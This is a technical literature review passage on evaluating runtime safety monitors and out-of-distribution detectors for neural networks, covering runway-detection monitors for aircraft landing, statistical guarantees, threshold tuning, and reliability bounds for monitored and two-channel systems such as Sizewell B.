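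In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) propose measuring a monitor's effect on the whole system. They define the safety gain as the hazard the monitor removes, the residual hazard as the hazard that remains, and the availability cost as the useful operation lost to the monitor. All three are averages over the conditions in which the system operates. The safety gain can be negative because wrong rejections can also be dangerous. In the table above, it is 179 per million for the moderate detector and −800 per million for the one that rejects everything.

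Guerin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute these averages in most practical applications, because doing so would require the boundaries of the operational design domain and an exact model of what happens after each prediction. They instead use a labelled test set that represents the intended conditions, and warn that monitoring research often neglects to check whether such assumptions hold. They also stress that good results with one network and application don't guarantee similar results elsewhere.

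Dario and colleagues applied these measures to the network that finds runways during landing. Without any monitor, the hazard was 0.202, meaning that the network made errors on roughly 20% of images. All their monitors together correctly rejected about half of the sources of error, at an availability cost of about 0.3. When they corrupted the images, the total hazard rose for every type and severity of corruption. On the original images, the OOD monitor had a safety gain similar to that of the other monitors at a much lower availability cost. On the corrupted images, it raised many alarms, which kept the residual hazard low, but it no longer had that advantage, so testing it on either set alone would have been misleading.

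### A statistical guarantee for the monitored network

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, argue that a neural network can't provide the necessary safety guarantee by itself, but that a network with a monitor might. They point out that a network is trivially safe, but useless, if its monitor rejects every input. The network is safe in that case because nobody acts on its output, but the whole system then relies on the fallback all the time, which in the example above is the most dangerous option in the table. The argument still shows that designers can make a monitored network safer by accepting fewer inputs, though they have to establish how many they can accept.

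The proposed answer is a statistical guarantee of the form

P(error rate ≤ ε) > 1 − δ.

Here ε is the highest acceptable error rate, and δ is the chance that the test data were misleadingly good. For example, if engineers test 3,000 independent inputs and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.1%. Bensalem and colleagues regard this as weaker than a guarantee that failures never happen, but they consider that infeasible in an uncertain environment.

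The Audi proof, which Cheng also worked on, rules out certain outputs for every accepted image. It is compatible with the 2023 proposal because the proposal is about whether the network's answer is right, which no runtime check on activations can establish with certainty.

The proposed monitor, like the one by Wu and colleagues, has "good" boxes, built from examples that the network got right, and "bad" boxes, built from its errors. The guarantee has two levels. Within each box, the data provide an upper bound on how often the box's verdict is wrong. Across all the boxes, a statistical test estimates how often future inputs will fall in a box with a reliable verdict. Bensalem and colleagues leave combining the two levels for future work, so their paper outlines an overall guarantee but does not prove it.

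Another problem is that their final formula bounds the error probability of the network itself, which a monitor can't change. The monitor reduces how many of those errors the system acts on, so the useful quantity is the probability that the network is wrong and the monitor accepts its answer.

A simple way to combine the boxes is to require all their limits to hold at once. Suppose there are 100 good boxes. If each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong, about five of them could be. To be 95% confident in all 100, engineers would need 99.95% confidence in each. Limiting the error rate to 1% in every box would then take 757 error-free test inputs per box, or 75,700 in total. Testing the accepted inputs as a single group would take only 299 error-free inputs for the same overall limit, but testing each box separately shows where the errors occur, which helps with repairs.

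These calculations require independent test inputs that were not used to build the boxes. A car that records ten images per second collects 75,700 in just over two hours, but these images are not independent, because most look nearly the same as the one before.

The test inputs must also come from the distribution that the system will encounter in operation, which is the "no distribution shift" assumption again. A statistical guarantee therefore still depends on an estimated assumption. Engineers no longer have to decide whether each image satisfies it, but they do have to show that the test drives represent future ones. If nobody tested the car on flooded roads, 75,700 error-free images give no information about how often it will drive into the water.

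## Do out-of-distribution detectors reject the inputs on which networks fail?

The statistical guarantee that Bensalem and colleagues propose depends on how often a network is wrong on the inputs its monitor accepts. Most tests of OOD detectors instead measure how well a detector separates images like the training data from images of another kind. The two measurements can differ because networks get some familiar inputs wrong and some unfamiliar inputs right.

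### Errors that a perfect OOD detector misses

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define a network's model scope, the term Dario and colleagues later adopted, as

D = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

where f(x) is the network's answer and Ω(x) is the true one. Every other input is out-of-model-scope. Retraining the network changes which inputs these are, but for any labelled image there is no doubt, since the answer is either right or wrong.

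The point at which inputs become out-of-distribution is hard to identify. Guérin and colleagues took a network that classified 93.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. When they brightened the images in three steps, its accuracy fell to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. These accuracies don't show at which step the images stopped belonging to the training distribution.

Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They combined each collection's ordinary test images with each of nine other sets of images. Three sets showed unknown classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained attacks, which are images with small deliberate changes that make a network fail. With two networks for each collection, this gave 54 scenarios.

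A perfect OOD detector would reject every image the testers added and accept every original one. Since the testers know which images they added, they can work out how it would perform. When the added images showed unknown classes, the network was bound to get all of them wrong, but the detector still rejected a median of less than 93% of the network's errors. The errors it missed were on original images. With altered images and attacks, it missed a larger share of errors and also rejected many images that the network got right.

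Even 93% is probably too high for ordinary use, because the figure depends on how many images of unknown classes the testers add. Suppose a network misclassifies 700 of 10,000 familiar images. If testers add 10,000 images of unknown classes, a perfect OOD detector rejects only those, which are 93.5% of the 10,700 errors. If they add only 100, it rejects 100 of 800 errors, or 12.5%. A car on its usual roads rarely meets anything of an unknown class, so the lower figure is more realistic for it.

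Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors. The box monitor by Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling and a monitor based on the Mahalanobis distance both use activations from a late layer. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's activations are from the nearest class average, adjusted for how widely each feature normally varies. The other four monitors use the network's confidence. The box monitor was clearly the most cautious of the six when the comparison was based on errors rejected, but not when it was based on unfamiliar images rejected. A developer who chose a monitor from an OOD ranking could easily pick the wrong one.

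Whether a monitor is meant to detect unfamiliar inputs or errors also affects how to build it. One of the networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. An OOD detector should accept images like these because they are familiar, but a monitor meant to catch errors shouldn't treat them as normal. When misclassified training images were left out, as in some earlier monitors, a simple box monitor caught an average of 77% of errors instead of 75%, and about 68% of its alarms were still real errors.

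### Tuning a threshold for a threat nobody has seen

Most monitors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which it triggers an alarm. Guérin and colleagues used the optimal threshold, which developers can't know before deployment. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when developers have to choose the threshold in advance.

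They used the same three image collections, the same nine threats for each collection, and 24 monitors (four methods on each of six networks). In each trial they took one threat as the target and tuned the threshold on one of four sets of images: familiar images only, familiar images with the target threat, familiar images with the other eight threats, or familiar images with all nine threats. They then tested the threshold on separate images, half from the familiar collection and half from the target threat.

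Tuning also requires a measure of success. F1 is a common choice that combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that are real errors, but tuning with it led to rejecting every test image in 116 of 864 trials. Dang and colleagues therefore corrected F1 for the imbalance between right and wrong answers. As an alternative, they used the geometric mean of the share of errors rejected and the share of correct answers accepted.

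Thresholds tuned with the target threat worked best, but adding the other eight threats made the results statistically no better than tuning with those eight alone. For developers who don't know what threat to expect, the best option was to tune on familiar images with the geometric mean. A large collection of assorted threats, which is easy to assemble from the internet, didn't help.

Their worked example, chosen because the tuning sets made a large difference, has a distance-based monitor protecting a CIFAR-10 network from one kind of attack. With the geometric mean as the measure, the thresholds gave these results:

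| Images used for tuning | Errors rejected | Correct answers rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar only | 90.9% | 31.9% |
| Familiar and the target attack | 87.9% | 28.7% |
| Familiar and eight other threats | 61.3% | 15.7% |

The three rows use the same monitor scores and differ only in the threshold, so the AUROC is 0.848 in each. AUROC, the usual metric in this field, is here the probability that a random error gets a more suspicious score than a random correct answer. From AUROC alone, a safety engineer couldn't tell whether the monitor would accept 9% of the errors or 39%.

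Tuning on the assorted threats worked badly because they included both odd-looking images that the network handled correctly and images with nearly invisible changes that made it fail. The tuning program set a lenient threshold to avoid rejecting the odd-looking images. Tuning on familiar images alone worked well in this example, probably because the attacked images closely resemble the originals.

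Instead of tuning the threshold, many papers set it so that the monitor accepts 95% of correct answers. In experiments by Dang and colleagues, the monitor caught significantly fewer errors with this threshold than with a tuned one, though it also rejected fewer correct answers. Developers can rarely tune on the target threat, because they would normally add any examples of it to the network's training data, and they want the monitor mainly for threats they haven't foreseen.

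### Three monitors for a runway detector

Dario and colleagues tested three kinds of monitor on a more realistic task, in which a small, fast object detector, YOLOv5-n, draws a box around the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The detector trained on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways, and the main test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. A box counts as correct only if its overlap with the true box is at least 70% of the area that the two boxes cover together.

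The ODD monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude, as measured by navigation sensors, with six ranges that define a normal approach, such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles and a roll of at most 10 degrees. It doesn't use the image. The OOD monitor computes the image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges, and rejects the image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images. The out-of-model-scope monitor records boxes around the values the network computes just before its output, using only correct detections.

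The shares below follow from the safety gains and availability costs that Dario and colleagues report:

| Monitor | Images rejected | Errors caught | Error rate among accepted images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 20.5% | 23% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 19.1% | 20% | 19.9% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 10.6% | 20% | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% | 17.7% |

A monitor that rejected a fifth of the images at random would catch about a fifth of the errors. The ODD and OOD monitors did hardly better. The out-of-model-scope monitor caught a similar number of errors but rejected correct answers on only 6.6% of images, compared with 15% to 16% for each of the other two. Even with all three monitors, the network was wrong on more than one in six of the accepted images. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many images for use in safety-critical systems.

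The corruptions were brightness, fog, noise and two kinds of blur, each at three strengths. In six of these 15 cases, the OOD monitor caught every error, but it did so by rejecting at least 99.8% of the images. With the mildest noise, for example, it rejected practically all images, although the network was still right on 68% of them. With medium frosted blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass, the network's error rate nearly doubled to 38.6%. The monitor rejected 19.4% of these images, about as many as without blur, and caught only 16% of the errors. The four properties it uses apparently change little under this kind of blur.

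The out-of-model-scope monitor had the opposite problem. Under the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images, but the monitor rejected only 6% of those errors while rejecting 46% of the correct answers. Dario and colleagues point out that such a monitor depends on the network's own computations, which the noise also disturbs. Another likely reason is that the monitor checks only the boxes the network draws, so it has nothing to check if the network finds no runway in a noisy image. Dario and colleagues recommend removing clearly abnormal images with the OOD monitor before using the out-of-model-scope monitor on the rest.

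### Checking for runway features inside the network

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks whether the features a prediction should depend on are present inside the network. The network locates the runway's four corners, which software can use to compute the aircraft's position. Errors of more than two pixels can shift the computed position by hundreds of metres. The median error on the test images was 1.9 pixels and the mean was 4.4, so some images had much larger errors.

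The network divides each image into 256 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. A separate program approximates each description by combining at most eight "atoms", which are patterns of numbers that recur in many patches, from a dictionary of 512. Valentin and colleagues looked at the patches in which particular atoms were most active. Some atoms matched recognisable things such as threshold markings, tarmac edges and the horizon, while others matched the look of one image source.

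They used this difference to sort the atoms. The images came from four sources, including a flight simulator and satellite maps. The half of the atoms whose activity varied least across the four sources counted as content, and the rest as style. The network's final step placed about 82% of its weight on content atoms. A second network, trained from scratch, had nearly the same share (80%) and a mean error of 7.4 pixels, so the share doesn't explain why one network was more accurate.

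The monitor summarises the parts of the image that most influence the prediction and lists which atoms are active there. Each atom it has selected can only count in favour of accepting the prediction, and the monitor rejects the prediction if too few are active. One version used 34 of the 512 atoms, of which 78% were content atoms, and reached an AUROC of 0.96. Engineers can also use its alarms to see which features were missing, which they can't do with a distance score.

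However, the 0.96 measures how well the monitor can tell whether a runway is in view, not how well it detects the network's errors. The images to accept were crops that contained the runway, and the images to reject were crops in which all four corners lay outside the frame. If the network places a corner 20 pixels from its true position, the test still counts the image as one to accept. Valentin and colleagues use "out-of-model-scope" to mean that expected features are missing, whereas Guérin and colleagues use it to mean that the network's answer is wrong. The data would allow a test of whether the monitor detects wrong answers, because the true corner positions are known for every image with a runway.

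The evidence has other gaps. The atoms came from the same test images later used to evaluate the monitor, and only its weights were fitted on a separate portion. Valentin and colleagues also note that if all four sources happen to share a feature such as clear skies, an atom for that feature would count as content.

### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Most of these detectors rely on a network trained only on familiar classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that no scoring method can make such a network suitable for detecting out-of-distribution inputs. Activation-based detectors check whether an image's activations are far from those of the training images, and confidence-based detectors check whether the network is unsure which known label to assign. Neither check establishes whether the image comes from a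 different distribution.

In one experiment, a network that could distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy was given pictures of dogs. Its training had not required it to learn how dogs differ from cats, and the dogs' activations overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.537, where guessing gives 0.5. Failing to reject inputs from unknown classes is also a failure by the out-of-model-scope criterion, because the network has no correct label to give them.

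To estimate how much of the problem is unavoidable, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on network activations for both familiar and unfamiliar images. Real detectors don't have the unfamiliar images in advance. Even with the largest network tested, pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC was below 95% on a difficult set of photographs. Real detectors did worse, largely because the right features to use can't be known in advance. For one network, the features that worked best for detecting one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others.

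Detectors based on the network's confidence were no more reliable. Across 14 networks, those set to accept 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones. They also tended to flag familiar photographs containing several objects, because the network's confidence was divided among the objects.

Li and colleagues tested several remedies. Training a network to give low-confidence predictions on a collection of outliers improved detection of most unknown classes, but reduced accuracy on altered images of known classes by more than 10%. They also added an "anything else" class to a network that classifies keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network correctly put bottles and cans in that class, but did poorly on hamsters and mice. Measuring uncertainty about a network's parameters doesn't solve the problem either,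 because that uncertainty shrinks as training data grow, whether or not unfamiliar images exist.

Even a perfect model of the training data is not enough to decide which inputs to reject. In a one-dimensional example, familiar values follow a normal distribution centred on 0 and unfamiliar values one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data gives −2 and 2 the same density. But the ratio of the unfamiliar density to the familiar one is e^(2x − 2), which is about 7.4 at x = 2 and about 1/400 at x = −2, so a detector should reject 2 much more readily than −2. The optimal rule by Franc and colleagues depends on the same kind of ratio, which nobody can compute from familiar data alone.

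*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) is the closest thing to a published reply, although it describes its findings as complementary. It traces an AUROC of 0.326, which is worse than guessing, to a mistake in a widely used benchmark, whose "unfamiliar" images included a class on which the network had trained. Correcting the mistake raised the AUROC to 0.911. Some apparent failures of OOD detection may therefore be due to faulty benchmarks. But the paper also found a performance gap between real detectors and ones with access to unfamiliar examples, which supports Li and colleagues.

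The remaining 5% may also be avoidable. The classifier that Li and colleagues used as a benchmark is linear and uses only one late layer. A more flexible detector, or one that uses the image itself, might find differences that this classifier can't.

The argument applies to a proof that assumes something about the scene, such as the absence of unknown animals, but not to one that assumes only the condition the monitor checks. In the second case, if a dog's activations lie in the recorded region, the network's output has the property proved for that region, even if the network calls the dog a cat.

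Detection can be just as poor outside photography. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors for networks that predict the properties of materials. Even with the best distance-based detector for each setting, the average AUROC was 0.553. The detectors closed at most 37% of the gap between withholding predictions at random and withholding them with perfect knowledge of which were unreliable.

### What a safety case would need

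A safety case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. In *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) derive two requirements for the detector's part of the argument. Every input it accepts must lie in the intended operational domain and must be one on which the network is certain. The network must have an error rate below a fixed limit whenever it is certain. They add that it may be enough to show directly that the error rate on accepted inputs is below the limit.

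Cheng and colleagues suggest judging a network's certainty by checking whether its answer is right and running it on slightly altered copies of the input, instead of relying on the network's own confidence.

The operational domain requirement is a reason not to judge detectors by the network's errors alone. The landing system's operational design domain excludes fog, but the network was still right on about 74% of images with moderate fog. A monitor should accept those images under the out-of-model-scope criterion, but reject all foggy images under the domain requirement. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, point out that an OOD input isn't necessarily unsafe. But the evidence in a safety case comes from the intended domain, so the case gives no guarantee outside it, even if the network works there.

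Some domains can't be recognised from an image. If a car may drive only in Munich, for example, an image-based detector is unlikely to distinguish Munich's streets from those of another German city. Cheng and colleagues therefore want developers to describe the domain by features such as weather and pedestrians. Another option is to measure position directly with navigation sensors, as the landing system does. But its ODD monitor doesn't check the weather, so it would accept a foggy approach from the right position.

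Cheng and colleagues propose testing both requirements statistically, on data such as a year of recordings from a fleet of cars. The data must include situations outside the domain, because otherwise the test would miss the detector's mistakes there. One way to collect such data is to install the sensors first for driver assistance, while owners still drive anywhere, and introduce automated driving in a restricted domain later.

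Hodge and colleagues ask for numerical targets, such as a maximum false-positive rate at a given true-positive rate, rather than a requirement that the detector be "robust". They also warn that good scores don't prove safety, since a system that fails 1% of the time can still cause serious harm. A numerical target also has to specify the test data, because a detector's error rates change with the mixture of inputs.

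Engineers would have to test a detector on the network that will be in use, and test it again after retraining that network. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 networks with the same architecture but different training methods. Many detectors did well after standard training and worse after other kinds, and a network's accuracy didn't reliably indicate how well detection would work.

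According to Valentin and colleagues, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance for machine-learning applications (Issue 2) identifies three things to monitor at runtime: the network's input, output and internal representation of the situation. They consider the internal representation the main gap in current practice. The agency's definition of the operational design domain (ODD), which Dario and colleagues quote, includes environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, so checking the aircraft's position covers only part of it.

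The limit on the network's error rate and the response to an alarm are matters for the whole system. The following demands concern the detector's own evidence, and the studies above meet them only in part:

| Demand | Closest evidence | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The detector accepts only inputs from the intended domain | Dario and colleagues check position and attitude directly | Checks on weather, lighting and visibility |
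| The network has a low error rate on accepted inputs | The same study allows this rate to be calculated, at 17.7% with all three monitors | A limit fixed in advance, and a much lower rate |
| The detector works with a threshold chosen before the final test | Dang and colleagues tune and test on separate images | Comparable results on threats absent from the tuning data |
| The monitor checks the network's internal representation | Valentin and colleagues detect missing runways | A test on images where the network is wrong |

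Guérin and colleagues' measure is the right one for the error-rate demand, and it requires only labelled images and the network's outputs. The threshold demand is harder to meet because a test set can't include a threat that nobody has thought of.

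## How can a detector's error rates be combined into a figure for the whole system?

Engineers usually test a network and its detector separately, but a safety case needs a figure for the whole system. Suppose a network fails on 1% of images, and its detector misses 5% of the unfamiliar images in a benchmark. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate of undetected failures on 0.05% of images. This estimate is right only if the detector also misses 5% of the images on which the network fails. It probably misses more, because glare that makes the network fail may well make the detector fail too.

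Programs that back each other up have the same problem. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, point to experiments in which separately developed programs for the same task did not fail independently. The explanation is that some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each of two programs fails on a random 10% of the hard ones and on nothing else. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000, so multiplying gives one joint failure in a million. In fact both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of inputs, or one in 10,000. The general formula is

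P(both fail) = P(A fails) · P(B fails) + Cov(θ_A, θ_B),

where θ_A and θ_B are the two programs' chances of failing on a given input. The covariance measures how far these chances rise and fall together, and here it is 99 times as large as the product. Estimating it for a real system is very difficult, because good programs rarely fail together in testing.

### A backup that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby avoid the covariance by estimating how likely the second program is to be perfect, instead of how often it fails. The idea came from work on Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems for shutting down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults. It was required to fail on at most one demand in 1,000, where a demand is an event to which the system must respond. The backup is hard-wired and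 so much simpler that engineers might reasonably believe its design has no faults, although a regulator would want to attach a probability to that belief.

Call the main system A and the backup B. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that B is not perfect. "Perfect" means that B would never fail because of a design fault, however long it ran. If p_A and p_B are known, then

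P(system fails) ≤ p_A · p_B.

The proof takes four steps:

1. Either channel can shut down the reactor, so the system fails only if both channels fail.
2. A perfect B never fails, so the system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
3. In the worst case, an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The probability of system failure is then the probability that A fails on this demand and B is imperfect.
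4. B's imperfection is a fixed fact about its design, the same for easy and hard demands. It therefore gives no information about whether A fails on this one, and the two probabilities multiply.

The last step wouldn't work if it used B's failure on this demand instead of B's imperfection, because a failure suggests that the demand is hard.

Nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly, and the same doubt can affect both estimates. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the developers understood the requirements. If they did, p_A is 0.0001 and p_B is 0.001, but if they didn't, the values are 0.01 and 0.1. Multiplying the average p_A by the average p_B gives a failure probability of about 12 in a million. Averaging the product over the two cases gives the correct figure of about 100 in a million.

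Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a term C, the probability of a fault common to both channels, such as a misunderstood requirement. They assume that a common fault would make the system fail on every demand. The bound becomes

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) · P_A · P_B.

An assessor estimates P_A and P_B on the supposition that there is no common fault. Rushby, in *On the reliability of Monitored Systems*, suggests 10⁻⁵ for C, 10⁻³ for P_A from random testing, and 10⁻³ for P_B from a machine-checked proof. The factor 1 − C is practically 1, so the result is

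10⁻⁵ + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

(The 2012 paper uses a more cautious 10⁻² for P_B and gets about 2 × 10⁻⁵.) Common faults account for 91% of the total in Rushby's example, so a better proof would hardly reduce that total. C is also the least certain of the three values. It follows the limits that British assessors place on such claims because they never fully trust their own understanding of a system.

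The 2012 paper describes an alternative by Littlewood and Povyakalo, which is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴, and 90% confident that p_B is below 10⁻⁴, can be 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. This requires no assumption about how the two doubts are related, but it leaves a 15% chance that the claim is wrong.

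### Which monitors can count as perfect?

At Sizewell B, both channels wait for a demand. In aircraft, one component often does all the work while a simpler monitor watches it and can raise an alarm. For this arrangement Littlewood and Rushby derive a bound that also counts the harm from unnecessary alarms:

risk per hour ≤ c₁ · (M₁ + F_A · P₁) + c₂ · (M₂ + F_B · P₂).

The first half covers undetected violations. F_A is how often the main component violates its safety requirement, P₁ is the probability that the monitor is imperfect at detecting violations, and c₁ is the cost of an undetected violation. M₁ is the rate of undetected violations caused by anything the main component and the monitor share, such as a sensor. The second half has the same form for unnecessary alarms, with F_B as the rate at which an imperfect monitor raises them.

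The Audi design fits the first half well. Here a violation is a forbidden output, and the monitor is the range check together with the proof. The monitor is perfect if the program compares the activations with the ranges correctly, the verifier's result is right and the deployed network matches the verified one. These are all fixed facts about the design, as step 4 of the argument requires. If the network alone would produce a forbidden output once in 1,000 hours, and the probability of a flaw in the check or the proof is one in 1,000, then accepted images lead to a forbidden output at most once in a million hours on average, apart from M₁.

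The size of M₁ depends on the claim. The proof covers every activation vector in the recorded region, so a dirty camera lens can't make the network produce a forbidden output on an accepted image. But if the claim is that the car stays on the road, the lens and the early layers affect both the steering and the check, and M₁ could easily exceed everything else.

For a detector with a measured miss rate, P₁ is 1, because a single miss in testing is enough to show that the detector isn't perfect. The bound then reduces to M₁ + F_A, as if the monitor weren't there. Such a detector may still prevent many failures, but this doesn't lower the bound.

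Proving that the detector computes its score correctly doesn't rule out errors, because the score may not match the event it is meant to detect. In 1997, American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, went into a series of stalls. A monitor was designed to treat roll rates above 40 degrees per second as implausible, and therefore as a sign that an electronic data link had failed. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, and the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the monitor worked as specified but checked the wrong condition. How well such a condition matches the real event varies from case to case, so engineers can estimate its reliability but can't claim perfection, as with other assumptions that can't be checked directly.

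The range check does much worse in the second half of the formula, which covers unnecessary alarms. Littlewood and Rushby count an alarm as unnecessary if the main component was behaving safely, and range monitors are known to raise such alarms, so P₂ is 1. At 10 images per second, Cheng's best monitor on the laboratory track would raise about 45 false alarms an hour. If one forbidden output went undetected every million hours, the unnecessary alarms would be the larger risk unless each did less than one 45-millionth as much harm as a forbidden output. The harm may be that small if an alarm only switches to another steering program, but not if it makes the car brake hard.

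Suppressing alarms can be dangerous too. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped on a flight from Hong Kong to London because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. An independent device monitored fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel-control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think this rule was probably meant to prevent false alarms. They suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier and seems unlikely to cause false alarms.

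### Does it help if the monitor is nearly perfect?

A range check may have a flaw that almost never matters, such as a rounding error that affects only activations at the very edge of the region. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand…*, extend the theorem to such cases. They call a channel quasi-perfect if it fails on at most a tiny fraction ε of demands. A reactor might face two demands a year for 50 years, for example, so an ε of 10⁻⁴ gives about a 99% chance of no failure in its lifetime. If p_B is now the probability that B is not even quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

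P(system fails) ≤ ε · (1 − p_B) + p_A · p_B.

The first term covers the case where B is quasi-perfect, because the system can't fail more often than B does. The second term is the old bound.

The main advantage is that tests can provide evidence of quasi-perfection. A long run without failures is compatible both with perfection and with a very low failure rate. In the worst case that an assessor's initial beliefs allow, even an endless run of successes doesn't raise the probability of perfection. Zhao and colleagues calculated how the same kind of run limits the probability that B is not quasi-perfect, with an ε of one in a million. The two columns assume different initial probabilities that B is perfect:

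| Demands without failure | Initially at least 22% likely to be perfect | Initially at least 90% likely to be perfect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 77.8% | 10.0% |
| 1,000 | 76.5% | 4.7% |
| 100,000 | 74.1% | 2.5% |
| 10 million | 0.014% | 0.00013% |

Passing the first 100,000 demands adds little confidence that a program is perfect, because a program that fails slightly more than once in a million demands has a 90% chance of passing them too. Judging by these numbers, which are illustrative, testing can't replace a strong initial reason to believe in perfection, such as a proof.

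How the assessor treats remaining doubts matters just as much. In one example, an assessor is 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁵ and 95% confident that p_B is below 10⁻². If both values could reach 1 in the other 5% of cases, the overall failure probability could be as high as 5%. If the assessor is also certain that p_A is at most 10⁻³ and p_B at most 10⁻¹, the bound falls to about 5 in a million.

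For an ordinary detector, quasi-perfection adds nothing. If one input in 1,000 violates the assumption and the detector misses 5% of those, it accepts 50 violations per million inputs. Calling the detector quasi-perfect with an ε of 0.00005 gives that same rate as a bound. The risk formula for a single input already contains this rate, and the bound counts every miss as harmful. The ε term has no factor for the network's own reliability, so a better network wouldn't lower it.

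### Combining confidence in several assumptions

A guarantee may depend on several estimated assumptions, each with its own monitor. Ruchkin and colleagues propose three steps for this case in their 2021 paper on confidence composition:

1. Verify the system under explicit assumptions, and write the condition for safety as a logical formula over them, such as "A₁ and A₂".
2. Build a monitor for each assumption that reports the probability that it holds, and calibrate the monitor on labelled data, so that assumptions reported as 80% likely hold about 80% of the time.
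3. Combine the reported probabilities in a way that follows the formula. For "A₁ and A₂", the simplest way is to multiply them.

For the underpowered car on a hill, the first assumption is that its starting position and sensor errors lie in a region where verification succeeded. The second is that the car moves as the model predicts, which is false if the hill is steeper than expected. For the underwater vehicle, the first assumption is that its position and heading lie in the verified region, and the second is that it turns as the model predicts, which is false if a fin sticks.

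Suppose the two monitors report M₁ and M₂, and their calibration errors never exceed e₁ and e₂. For errors of any realistic size, the average error of the product M₁M₂ is then at most

√(Var(M₁) · Var(M₂)) + e₁ + e₂ + e₁e₂.

If each monitor's reports have a standard deviation of 0.2 and each error is at most 5 percentage points, the bound is about 14 points. A separate bound limits overconfidence. If the product of the monitors' reports is x, and x is larger than both errors, e₁ and e₂, the probability that both assumptions hold is at least (x − e₁)(x − e₂). With errors of at most 5 points, a product of 95% therefore guarantees only an 81% probability that both hold. Even with perfectly calibrated monitors, a product of 50% guarantees only a 25% probability.

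Both bounds apply only to two assumptions joined by "and". They also require the assumptions to be independent once the combined confidence is known, and each monitor to contain all the relevant information about its own assumption. The bound on the average error also requires that knowing the combined confidence doesn't make the individual reports more variable. In their experiments, Ruchkin and colleagues found that the independence condition was approximately true and the variability condition was always true, but they have no general proof of either.

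Wrongly assuming independence can overstate safety much more for "or" than for "and". Suppose each of two assumptions holds 90% of the time. If they are independent, both hold 81% of the time. If the same rain causes every violation of either, both hold 90% of the time, so multiplying gives too low a figure. If the violations never coincide, both hold 80% of the time, so multiplying overstates safety by only one percentage point. Now suppose the car needs only one of two sensors, each of which works 90% of the time. If they fail independently, at least one works 99% of the time. If they only fail together, in rain, at least one works 90% of the time, and the chance of having no working sensor is 10%, ten times the 1% calculated by assuming independence.

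The table shows how well the different confidences predicted safety. The first number for each system is the average calibration error in percentage points, and the second is the AUROC, which would be 0.5 for guessing:

| Confidence used | Car on a hill | Underwater vehicle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First monitor alone | 28.5, 0.70 | 11.1, 0.80 |
| Second monitor alone | 24.1, 0.67 | 23.9, 0.66 |
| Product | 12.9, 0.78 | 10.7, 0.82 |
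| Weighted average | 22.3, 0.74 | 18.8, 0.81 |
| Logistic regression | 12.9, 0.76 | 7.9, 0.83 |
| Bayesian updating | 32.8, 0.76 | 14.0, 0.92 |

The product distinguished safe from unsafe runs better than either monitor alone. The last two methods need data in which both monitors ran together, whereas the product lets separate teams calibrate the monitors. Even the best results are off by 8 to 13 points on average. That may be accurate enough to decide when to slow down, but these methods are far too imprecise to support a figure like 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

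### Monitors that combine many readings

A monitor may also apply a logical rule to a series of detector readings. *Compositional Probabilistic Analysis of Temporal Properties Over Stochastic Detectors* (Ruchkin, Sokolsky and colleagues, 2020) applies such a rule to the same kind of underwater vehicle, which follows a pipeline and must surface if it gets lost. Each second, a detector reports the pipeline as visible, not visible or uncertain. The monitor raises an alarm if the detector does not detect the pipeline in one reading and then reports it as not visible for the next d seconds.

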